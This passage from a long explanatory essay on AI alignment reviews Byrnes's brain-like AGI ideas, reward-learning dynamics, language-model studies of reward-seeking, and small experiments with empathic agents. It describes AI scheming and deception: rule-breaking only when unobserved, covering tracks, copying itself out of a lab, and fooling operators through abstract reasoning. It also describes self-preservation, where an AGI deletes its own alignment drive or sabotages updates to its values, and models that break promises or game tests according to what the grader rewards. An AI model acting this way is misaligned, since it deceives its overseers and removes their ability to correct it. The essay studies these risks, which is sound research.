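Here *g* is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If ΔL is 0.05, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers reaches half of them after about 92 batches, while one that starts in one in a million answers takes about 276. The researchers fitted the constant to a single run, then used the same approach to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

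Training can weaken a behaviour that is too rare to begin with. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models played games in which using a key usually worked but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in their initial training text showed the switch, 9 of 10 runs in one set-up learned to make it. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key, and the models did worse than before. Practice in every situation wasn't necessary, though. In one run, the model's probability of switching under one of the rules rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the hammer under that rule. An AGI might likewise help in kinds of emergency it had never met, provided it had learned to help in other situations.

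### What gets the credit

The learning rule adjusts the value of whatever the agent was thinking about when a reward arrived, regardless of why it arrived. When an AGI solves a supervisor's problem and the supervisor smiles, the AGI may be thinking about the problem, the smile or its own success, and any of these could become more appealing. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, because running right had always led to the coin.

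An agent's learned motives depend heavily on which thought comes first. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes calls this effect "finders keepers", and psychologists call it blocking. Once the agent can predict a reward, there is no prediction error left to correct, so a better explanation that comes along later gets no credit. Suppose smiles and real help always occur together and bring a reward of 10. An agent that notices smiles first will come to value them at 10. When it later understands real help, smiles already predict the whole reward, so real help gets 0. If the agent had understood both from the start and learned about them equally fast, it would value each at 5.

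The difference shows up when pleasing someone and helping them require different actions. The first agent values a lie that produces a smile at 10 and unwelcome but useful advice at 0. The second values each at 5. Doubling the reward from the beginning would not have helped, because the first agent would value the lie at 20 and the advice still at 0.

Byrnes expects an AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because how it comes across affects what the listener does next. The motive learned first tends to persist ("finders keepers"), so the AGI would keep wanting to seem honest rather than to be honest. But the same effect gives some protection against an agent that wants reward for its own sake. A child learns early that eating sweets is rewarding. Learning years later that certain brain signals accompany the same reward doesn't make the child long for those signals. Byrnes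 expects that some desire for reward itself could still form, though it would probably be weak and compete with other desires.

Reward can also strengthen traits that merely accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial policy. The reward function stayed the same and depended only on the quality of each action, while the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an unrelated trait. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If an AGI's most helpful plans also tended to be its most secretive ones, rewarding helpfulness could make it more secretive.

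### Rewards that see only outward behaviour

A signal that depends on detection can teach a lesson its designers never intended. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 5. Supervisors impose a penalty of 100 on every violation they catch, but they catch only 2% of them. On average, a violation is worth

5 − 0.02 × 100 = +3

The agent learns to break the rule even though the penalty is 20 times the gain. To make violations reduce expected reward, the designers would need a penalty above 250 or a detection rate above 5%.

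Even that works only if the agent can't tell when it is being watched. Suppose nobody is watching for half of its opportunities, and supervisors catch 4% of violations in the other half, so the overall catch rate is still 2%. With a penalty of 1,000, a violation is worth −35 on average when someone is watching and +5 when nobody is, so an agent that can tell the difference will behave well only when someone is watching.

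Byrnes generalizes this in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on what is visible from outside the agent, such as a game score or a rating of the agent's answers. Because some violations are rewarded, such a function reinforces "follow the rules unless I can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow the rules", so he expects the agent to end up with the former motive. The first evasions might be trivial, such as leaving out a minor detail. Over time, the agent might learn to write reports nobody can follow, and then to cover its tracks. It might eventually copy itself out of the lab, since a copy with money and computers outside would help with almost any goal.

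Byrnes points out that a game-playing program can already learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. An AGI should learn "follow the rules except when nobody will notice" just as easily, especially if it has seen the exception work to its advantage. This is his answer to the objection that learning algorithms are biased toward simple rules, and that "follow the rules" is simpler without the exception.

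Designers could also set traps, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that end in punishment. Byrnes compares an agent that has fallen for a few traps to a prisoner punished for several failed escapes. The prisoner will still walk out if a riot leaves the gate open, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail without reducing his wish for freedom. The comparison is a little unfair, because a prisoner has many other reasons to want freedom, whereas an agent's desire to break rules might come only from the violations that went unpunished. If 10% of opportunities were traps that looked exactly like the rest, a violation would be worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average, and the agent would learn to avoid them all. So traps can shape motives as long as the agent can't recognize them, but Byrnes expects a very powerful AGI to recognize them.

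Today's chatbots seem to count against his argument, since developers train them on ratings of their answers and they don't appear to want to launch coups. Byrnes replies that their competence comes mostly from human writing rather than this training, and that developers limit how far the training can change the model. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), researchers tested such a limit by raising the reward for two formatting habits under different penalties for drifting from the original model. Formatting increased at about the same initial rate under every penalty, but a larger penalty made it level off sooner and lower. Byrnes thinks a comparable limit would stop a brain-like AGI from doing anything impressive. He adds that newer models, which learn more from reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, do lie and cheat.

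The alternative is a reward that responds to what the agent is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering to buy Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporizes a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone ever to find out. He would refuse, because he would still know about the aliens, and the thought of their suffering is as unpleasant to him as stubbing a toe. The detection rate for such a drive doesn't depend on supervisors, but it can still fall if the agent learns to avoid the thought.

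### Whether consequentialist desires wear down the others

Even if training produces the intended motives, they have to coexist with others of a different kind. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. This wastes money if the customer wants a particular pizza for dinner, but not if the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. The desire for a particular pizza is consequentialist because it concerns how things end up, whereas the desire to see the waiter run concerns what happens along the way.

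Sympathy would make an AGI with human-like social drives want a happier world, and pride would make it want to be honest and respectful now. The worry is that the first desire will gradually override the second. AI safety researchers call one version of this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an agent whose favourite plan is prohibited picks the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safe motives needn't resemble human ones, but it doesn't answer this concern.

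Byrnes's example is an AGI that wants to fill the universe with hedonium but also wants to follow society's norms. It wouldn't force hedonium on anyone, but it might gradually shift the norms until people no longer objected.

A small model shows how gradual steps could succeed. Norms lie on a scale from 0, where they are today, to 1, where people accept hedonium. The desire to respect norms penalizes a shift of size *d* by 10d², and reaching 1 is worth 5 to the consequentialist desire. A single leap incurs a penalty of 10, so the agent rejects it. A hundred steps of 0.01 incur a penalty of only 0.001 each, or 0.1 in total, so the gradual plan has a net value of 4.9.

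In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a similar failure within a single train of thought. In his scenario, trainers have taught an AI to drop any thought it recognizes as deceptive, but the AI still wants to finish its task, and deceiving its operators would help. When its thinking stalls, it looks for a way around the obstacle. It might restate the problem in abstract terms, solve that version and translate the solution back into actions. Those actions deceive the operators, although none of the thoughts that led to them looked deceptive. In Soares's view, the underlying difficulty is that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the world, so a good problem-solver will keep rediscovering it.

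Byrnes replies that such stories make the non-consequentialist desire stupid and short-sighted, though it could use the same intelligence as the desire it opposes. An AGI that wants to respect people would notice and dislike that it was steadily changing their norms. In the model, it would compare the end of the plan with today's norms, find a shift of 1 and reject the gradual route as firmly as the leap. If Soares's AI truly wanted not to deceive anyone, it would have a reason to check how the translated plan would affect its operators' beliefs before acting on it.

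Byrnes raises a further objection to this reply in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist objects that the optimist relies on two conflicting claims, that the desire to be good is safe because it doesn't aim at outcomes and that it looks far enough ahead to protect norms. The optimist answers that an agent can care about the whole story of its life and about what sort of force it is in the world, and that cooperating today and steering towards a good future both belong in an appealing story. The pessimist replies that the two will still sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the agent will then give the future enough weight.

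Most people would never push someone into an experience machine, and the optimist takes this as evidence that the two kinds of desire can coexist. The pessimist suspects that human culture is heading toward such machines in the long run. The optimist replies that culture drifts because nobody controls it, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan ahead.

In 2026, Byrnes concluded that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that the failure could well happen in practice if the balance is off. He thinks some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, but doesn't know which. His reply to Soares depends on how much the weaker desire influences the search for plans. If it only affects how the agent scores the plans that come up, the agent can reject plans that look bad but may miss a harmful plan in an unfamiliar form. To catch such a plan, the weaker desire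 must also motivate the agent to look for hidden harm, which the other desire discourages because it takes time and effort away from other things.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, from 2022, treats competition between motives as the normal state of a trained mind. On their account, reinforcement builds many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. For example, a taste for sweets might strongly influence someone's decisions outside a sweet shop but have no effect in a meeting.

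In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner applies the theory to an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its designers reward it for approaching diamonds while it is still simple, so that an attachment to diamonds forms early, alongside other motives. Once the AI can reflect on itself, it realizes that its motives have to share one future and that more training could alter any of them. Turner expects the motives to reach something like a bargain, in which the AI adopts plans that serve several of them and protect them all from change. The attachment to diamonds only needs enough influence for the AI to make a lot of diamonds.

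Partial influence is more likely to be enough for some alignment motives than for others. If concern for people had a fifth of the influence in a very powerful AGI, a fifth of its resources might be more than enough for people to live well. But an AGI can't be called honest if it is honest only a fifth of the time, or corrigible if it accepts shutdown only sometimes.

Soares criticized Turner's proposal that same year. He doubted that the early motive would be about diamonds rather than something correlated with them in training, and he expected the outcome of reflection to depend on details that nobody controls. Finders keepers lends some support to both views, since it suggests that early motives tend to survive, as Turner's proposal requires, but may be about the wrong thing, as Soares fears. Turner presents the bargaining as a plausible story, not as something observed.

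In Byrnes's picture of the brain, a single value function rates each thought as a whole, so motives compete by raising or lowering that rating, not by negotiating as separate parties. He agrees that the result will be somewhat incoherent. The same action can seem attractive or unattractive depending on how a person thinks about it, as when people talk themselves into exercising. A motive may therefore win because of how the agent happens to describe its options.

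### How a winning motive can protect itself

While one motive is stronger than the others, an agent can act on it to change its future rewards so that the motive stays stronger permanently. A recovering opioid addict does this by taking naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids so that using them doesn't train the value function to assign them more value.

An AGI could do the same to its alignment drive. Suppose it has learned to love mathematics and, somewhat less, to care about people, and it finds a way to delete the alignment drive from its own code. The plan scores +6 on its love of mathematics, because the AGI would face fewer distractions, and −4 on its concern for people, because without the drive it might come to neglect them. The total is +2, so it deletes the drive. After that, helping people brings no reward, and the learning rule lowers the value of helping each time the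 AGI does it, until that value reaches zero. If its concern for people had been the stronger motive, the AGI would have left the drive in place and might have defended it against tampering. Designers would therefore want that concern to be clearly stronger before the AGI understands its own code well enough to edit it.

People don't defend all their desires equally. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his favourite ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually stopped him loving his children. The second change threatens something he wants for the future, so he has a reason to prevent it now. He expects an AGI with desires about the future to sabotage the process that updates its desires, unless it comes to like that process, which would be one form of corrigibility. If designers had good enough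 tools for reading a brain-like AGI's concepts, which nobody has, they might find its concept of "the updates continue undisturbed" and directly give that concept a high value.

### Whether to keep updating the agent's desires

Designers would have to decide how long the reward function should go on shaping what the agent wants. Return to the rule that supervisors enforce 2% of the time, and say the rule is against lying. The agent starts with a strong aversion to lying, worth −20. Lies actually bring +3 on average. If each lie closes 10% of the gap, then after *n* lies the agent's estimate is, on average,

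3 − 23 × 0.9ⁿ

This becomes positive after 20 lies. At first the aversion persists because an agent that hates lying rarely lies, and so rarely discovers that lying brings reward. The aversion would probably begin to weaken through doubtful cases, such as a convenient omission, which the agent doesn't regard as lies.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls an agent's desires over-sculpted when they come to fit the reward function so closely that they also fit its mistakes. For example, an agent that earns reward from human feedback might kidnap people's families to get better feedback.

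The designers could instead freeze the aversion at −20. But the agent would keep learning about the world, and what it had learned to avoid would gradually lose its meaning. For example, it might invent ways of influencing people that its old idea of lying doesn't cover. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting, and he thinks it also explains some human problems, such as phobias, where people avoid the experiences that would correct their fear.

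Designers face a similar choice about values in general. If they lock in the judgement that torture is bad, they rule out some moral growth, and the result may break when the agent's understanding changes radically. If they lock in nothing, they can't predict what the agent will want after such a change.

People seem to combine learning with pauses in learning. Byrnes thinks that the brain's learned detector for other people updates only when someone is physically present. At other times it still responds to thoughts about people but doesn't learn from them. As a result, most people don't gradually learn that it is fine to betray an absent friend, even though the friend's absence makes it easy. Designers could copy this by pausing updates only when the signal is unreliable. Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates after a certain time would be too crude. In *Notes on technical alignment via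 human-like social drives*, he also withdraws an earlier suggestion that pausing updates makes an agent kinder. Pausing alone produces things like phobias and caution, so the kindness has to come from a reward that responds to the right thing, such as the belief that the aliens are happy.

If forced to choose, Byrnes would mostly keep updating, because people already live with that option. He hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about. He would also have it think and advise before it built any radical new technology, so that fewer of its ideas went out of date at once. He admits that hard thinking about philosophy might upset its concepts anyway. His hope assumes that good motives already dominate, because an AGI with bad motives would use the same foresight to protect those.

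### Evidence from language models

Researchers can use language models to check whether training makes an agent care about its intended task or about whatever earns reward. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader, the program or model that scores the answers, rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders valued finishing the task.

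The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

The early figures need careful interpretation, because both were well below that version's rate before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the models more honest in general. But they found a similar trend across 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the grader's supposed taste gained influence relative to that of users or developers. When the documents set two other parties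 against each other, such as users and developers, the balance changed comparatively little. They also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

Reinforcement learning may not always produce this motive. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried the method used on o3 on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and reported no such effect. This was a training-course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result.

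A model that follows its grader may behave well for long periods. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that sees how to fake a passing test, reasons that the grader would probably catch it, and does the job properly instead. The model does what its designers wanted, so this isn't specification gaming. But its good behaviour depends on whether it expects to be caught, like that of the agent that follows a rule only when someone is watching.

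Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, offer a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments about these pressures that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

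Training in varied environments can favor a general strategy over habits that each work in only one environment. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, each raising the log-odds of whatever strategy worked by 0.01. With one environment, a habit that works only there and a general strategy of working out what the grader wants can both gain 10. With 100 environments, each habit gets only ten updates and gains 0.1, while the general strategy works everywhere and still gains 10.

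This seems to conflict with finders keepers, which favours whatever motive the agent learns first, but the two effects apply in different conditions. An early habit can block later ones as long as it keeps earning the full reward, because there is nothing left to correct. In varied training, habits keep failing in new environments, and each failure gives a more general strategy another chance to earn credit.

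A brain-like AGI would learn in the real world, which is far more varied than any set of coding tests. That variety could favour a general desire for reward or approval. It could also favour real concern for people, if that concern earned reward in most situations the agent met. A drive that fires once in 1,000 steps would have little chance of producing a learned motive this way.

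## Experiments with artificial agents that have social and selfish rewards

Nobody can yet test an alignment drive in a brain-like AGI, but researchers have given much simpler agents both a social reward and a selfish one. These agents learn by trial and error in small grids or games. Helping another agent usually sets them back on their own task, so their behaviour shows which reward is stronger.

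### Whether seeing another's need is enough

The sociopaths Byrnes describes know how other people feel but don't care. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tests this distinction between knowing and caring in artificial agents. The first world in the paper imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. It contains two agents, each with either high or low energy. One agent, the possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which cannot act. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and then stays low until it eats. If either agent stays low for ten steps, the episode ends.

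As in the homeostatic formula, the possessor earns reward by reducing a deficit:

D = D_own + w D_partner

Yoshida and Man compared possessors with *w* = 0 and *w* = 0.5, and let some of each kind see the partner's energy. With *w* = 0, the possessor rarely passed food and episodes stayed short, even when it could see that its partner was starving. With *w* = 0.5, both agents lasted much longer. These possessors passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low if they could see it, but those that couldn't see it passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it.

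The failure at *w* = 0 follows from the design. Passing food earns the agent nothing and exposes it to a 10% chance of running low, so information about its partner's need gives it no reason to help. The other half of the result is more informative, because it shows that an agent with a social reward can still help wastefully.

Yoshida and Man tried only one positive weight, 0.5, which is far more than this world requires. One pass keeps the partner's energy high for ten steps on average, with a 10% risk that the possessor will have low energy for one step. If the possessor can see when its partner's energy is low, passing is worthwhile when 10*w* is greater than 0.1, so any weight above about 0.01 should be enough.

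The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. In one, the possessor had to carry food across a row of five positions. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could collapse and need feeding. These two agents shared one neural network, so each was learning to help a copy of itself.

In all three worlds, the reward function read the partner's energy directly from the simulator. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced this direct reading with an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from an agent's energy. The possessor learns to infer its own energy from its expression, then applies the same decoder to its partner's expression. This is a simple version of the predictors in Byrnes's proposed circuit.

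In the five-position world, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps when the possessor both cared about its partner's energy and used the decoder to track it, but for only about 350 steps when it tracked the energy without caring. Unexpectedly, a possessor that cared but had an untrained decoder kept the pair alive for 1,100 to 1,600 steps on average, perhaps because frequent feeding works in this world even when the possessor misreads its partner. The decoder relies on both agents expressing hunger in the same way, which an AGI and a person would not do.

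### How strong the empathy has to be

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, varied the strength of the social reward. They work in Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In their first test, agent A crosses a grid, losing 1 per step and earning 10 at its goal. Agent B wanders through a dangerous area and turns red when it is in distress. A can relieve B by going to a different square first. A's reward is

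R = R_task + R_empathy

Agent A first gets into trouble and learns to associate turning red with its own distress. After that, seeing agent B turn red activates the same artificial neurons as A's own distress, and A receives the empathy reward when they stop firing. The researchers set A's empathy level between 0 and 100% by inhibiting a share of these neurons.

A helped in every episode at 95%, in five to nine out of ten at 70%, in three to six out of ten at 45%, and in none at 20% or below. Helping began when the empathy reward was about 90% as large as the task reward. Agents that never helped lost 5 on the way to their goal. In a separate test, agents at 95% lost 12 on average, so helping took roughly seven extra steps.

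The second test put three agents among ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points and takes 4 points from the agent that clears it, so an agent gains 2 points if it clears a drift itself and 6 if another agent does. The table shows how many drifts the group cleared when all three agents had the same empathy level.

| What each agent can see | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
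| Whole 8 × 8 grid | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 5 × 5 window | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 3 × 3 window | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

When agents have a full view, most of the change happens between 25% and 75%, and almost none above 75%. Agents at 50% cleared more drifts when their view was narrower. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents wait to see what others do, and that a narrower view made them act on their own.

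The paper also reports that its agents outperformed several others, including a standard learning algorithm with no social reward, which cleared 4.3 drifts. But the paper's own model cleared only 0.3 when its empathy was set to zero. The two learners must differ in some other important way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of empathy.

### Rescuing people without breaking things

A social reward can also conflict with caution. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, from the same group, took their test from the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, either to free someone or to clear a shortcut. Its reward is

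R = (R_task − αR_damage + βR_empathy) / ((α + β)/2)

To calculate the damage and empathy terms, the agent makes up random goals and learns how well it could achieve them from each position. The damage term penalizes actions that leave it less able to achieve them than doing nothing would. The empathy term makes a similar comparison from the other agent's position. If the other agent is stuck in a vat, it can achieve very little, so freeing it scores well. The agent learns this because it can get stuck in a vat too.

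With all three terms, the agent rescued the trapped person in more than 99% of late training episodes in each of the four layouts that had one. In the simplest layout without a trapped person, it left more than 99% of the vats intact, but in a C-shaped layout where nobody was trapped, it broke a third of the vats on average.

The choice of layout could easily have misled the researchers. An agent with only the task reward rescued the person 98.7% of the time in one layout, because the vat stood between the agent and the goal, but it never rescued the person when the vat was off to one side.

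Tong and colleagues mostly kept α and β equal and tried values from 1 to 20. The results hardly differed, except that at 1 the agent smashed empty vats to take a shortcut. Because of the division in the formula, raising both weights from 1 to 20 leaves the damage and empathy terms at the same strength and makes the task reward 20 times smaller. Tong and colleagues describe the results as robustness, but the test shows that reducing the task reward further has little effect once it is already small enough.

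### Groups that have to share the work

Older experiments gave every member of a group a social reward. Many used a game called Clean Up, in which agents earn 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone leaves them to clean a polluted river. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues made unequal scores unpleasant. With *N* agents, agent *i* receives

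rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here *x* is a running total of an agent's recent rewards, α is the penalty for being behind, and β is the penalty for being ahead. In groups of five that disliked being ahead, two agents consistently cleaned the river, and the whole group did well. Disliking being behind worked better in games where agents had to avoid overharvesting, because it led them to punish those who took too much. The benefit of disliking being ahead disappeared when the researchers delayed the social reward, which suggests that the reward has to arrive soon after the action it is meant to teach.

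McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the members of a group different degrees of concern for each other. Agents from these mixed groups learned more general and more successful behaviour than agents from uniform ones. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with a preference for equality:

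U = (αR_self^ρ + (1 − α)R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls, it approaches maximin. Agents with this reward earned more in total than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and shared the earnings more equally.

All of these agents could read each other's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that access. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same model to estimate how well another agent is doing from what that agent sees and does. In Clean Up, they cooperated about as well as agents that could read the true rewards.

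The social reward that produced the most apples also produced the least fair division of work. Five agents whose social reward rose with the others' average reward, and who could read the true rewards, collected 1,530 apples. But the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, and each did roughly a fifth of both the eating and the cleaning. Someone who measured only the group's total would choose the first social reward, even though it led the cleaners to give up almost everything they could have earned for themselves.

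### Language models that drift towards one goal

A brain-like AGI would have to keep its drives in balance over a long period. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could balance several goals for 100 steps. At each step, the models read a separate score for every goal and replied with numbers. The scores weren't used to train the models, so the experiment tests how they handle goals given in text rather than what they learn from reward.

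In one task, the models had to keep a level near a target while it drifted at random. They received a reward of 1 for each unit they added, and a penalty of 10 for each unit of deviation once the level was more than 10 away from the target. Both models mostly managed this with one level. With two independent levels, they often did well for a while and then pushed one far above its target. By the end of the worst run shown, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units per step to a level already more than 10,000 too high, for a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000.

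In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, with a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one goal from the eleventh step onwards. At the last step, those ten units earned about 0.9, but would have earned 6.3 on the neglected goal. The imbalance penalty at that step was 460. Telling the models to balance the goals helped but didn't eliminate the failures.

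The models' behaviour earned lower scores than balance would have, so they weren't exploiting the scoring. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest the models may have been copying their own recent answers, turning a small drift into a pattern. They also suspect that training on weighted sums favours extreme choices, and propose concave rewards as a remedy, but they tested neither idea. Some runs went well throughout, and both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. None of the goals was social, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that a level could represent the state of someone else's body.

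### Whether behaviour changes gradually with the weight

Zhao and colleagues averaged their rescue results over many random layouts, which may be why the results look gradual. At intermediate empathy levels, helping dropped sharply as the distance to the rescue square increased. This drop would be expected if the agent acts on a weighted sum of its rewards. For example, if relieving B adds 6 to the agent's total and each step subtracts 1, the agent should take a five-step detour to help but not a seven-step one.

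If the detours in a test range evenly from one step to ten, raising the empathy reward from 0 to 10 would steadily raise the average rate of helping, but the choice in any particular layout would flip all at once. Slightly weakening the alignment drive could therefore make an agent stop helping altogether in the situations where helping requires the most sacrifice. A designer who saw only the average might instead expect the agent to become slightly less helpful everywhere.

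These experiments don't settle the question because none varied the weight in small steps while holding the situation fixed. Yoshida and Man used only one positive weight. Tong and colleagues held their layouts fixed but tried only a few weights, nearly all high enough to produce the same behaviour.

### Whether a setting carries over

Mohamed and colleagues chose new weights for each game and group size, which suggests that they didn't expect one setting to work everywhere. One of their settings failed even in the game it was tuned for. In that game, Escape Room, some agents must pull a lever, taking a penalty of 1 each, so that others can leave through a door and earn 10. For one kind of social reward, the researchers picked a small weight because it was enough in three tuning runs. In eight new runs that differed only in their random starting points, the agents reached about half the best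 possible score.

A larger failure occurred when the researchers limited each agent's view to a window around itself. The inequity-averse agents that shared work evenly in Clean Up judged each other partly by estimated future rewards, since an agent that has just cleaned the river will soon have apples to eat. The limited view made these estimates misleading, and cooperation collapsed even with retuned weights. Removing the estimates partly restored cooperation.

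Some settings did carry over. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as much as the others did, the researchers reused the old weights. The five agents still shared more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards, and produced about as much.

The effect of a social reward can also depend on the agent's partner. In the snowdrift game, an agent with 75% empathy cleared fewer drifts when its partner had 100% empathy and could do the work. When its partner rarely cleared any, it cleared almost as many as a fully empathic agent would. A test with helpful partners would therefore underestimate how much this agent does when nobody else will help.

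### Ways around the social reward

Agents can satisfy inequity aversion without making anyone better off. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, agents that could read true rewards and were strongly penalized for being ahead stopped eating apples in Clean Up, since everyone is equal when nobody has anything.

The penalty for being ahead can outweigh the reward for eating an apple even when its weight, β, is small, because the penalty is applied to a running total of rewards. Suppose the total keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, and an agent eats one apple while the others have none. It is ahead by 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, so the penalties add up to 10β, which is more than the apple's reward of 1 if β is above 0.1.

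Penalizing agents for being behind caused a different problem in Commons Harvest, a game about leaving enough apples to regrow. Agents there can fire a beam that reduces their own reward by 1 and the reward of whoever it hits by 50, so the penalty gave agents a reason to fire at those ahead of them. Inequity-averse agents that could read true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and the group's average score was −1,935. This result supports Byrnes's plan to leave spite out of an AGI, although these agents harmed their rivals only to reduce a gap.

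Other agents can also exploit a social reward. Zhao and colleagues let agent B fake distress half the time when it was safe, and tested agent A at 95% empathy in ten trials of up to 100 steps each. A carried out 124 real rescues and 63 fake ones, and reached its own goal in only four trials. This was partly because of the fake distress, but also because B kept wandering back into danger after being rescued and A had no limit on how much it would help.

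The researchers then had A check whether B's surroundings were dangerous, based on what had caused A's own distress. A stopped making fake rescues and reached its goal in all ten trials. The researchers acknowledge that this worked because the deception was easy to detect. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) protect agents by having them adjust their generosity to each other according to learned relationships. In an AGI, this would be another context gate that could reduce its concern for people as well as for cheats.

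None of these experiments tested whether an agent would learn to look away from suffering. In the snowdrift game, highly empathic agents cleared fewer drifts when they could see only the squares next to them. They may have moved away from distressed agents or failed to notice them, and we can't tell which from the number of drifts cleared. The agents also had no way to disable their own detectors or build something that looked like a happy partner, so the absence of such behaviour is no evidence that a more capable agent would avoid it.

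### What the small worlds leave out

In most of these worlds, the programmers decided what counts as helping. Passing food always feeds the partner, and smashing the right vat always frees the person inside. An AGI would have to work out what helps, and could be wrong or find something that only looks like help.

The programmers also did much of the work of detecting need. Zhao and colleagues' grid shows distress as a colour, and Tong and colleagues' agent receives the trapped person's position as part of its observations. Mohamed and colleagues withheld other agents' rewards, but during training they still gave each agent a record of what the others saw and did. People don't provide such a record or reliable labels for their feelings.

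The selfish rewards were mostly for food or for reaching a goal. None of the experiments made a social reward compete with curiosity, the conflict that a designer of a brain-like AGI would face from the start of training. The experiments also included nothing like Approval Reward, so they give no evidence on whether pride would restrain sympathy as Byrnes expects.

A project called aintelope set out to test ideas closer to Byrnes's. In its 2022 announcement, *brain like agi project aintelope*, the team proposed to show that a few simple instincts can shape how simulated agents behave, including how they treat each other. According to *aintelope project update*, the team spent much of its effort in 2023 on its platform and code.

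The biggest difference between the agents in these experiments and a brain-like AGI is planning. The reinforcement learning agents learned by repetition which actions tend to earn reward, in some cases over millions of attempts. They didn't use a model of the world to search through plans they had never tried. An AGI could use such a search to find the rare harmful plan that its alignment drive fails to detect, so agents that can't search this way will look safer than an AGI with the same reward function.

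## Choosing and testing the strengths

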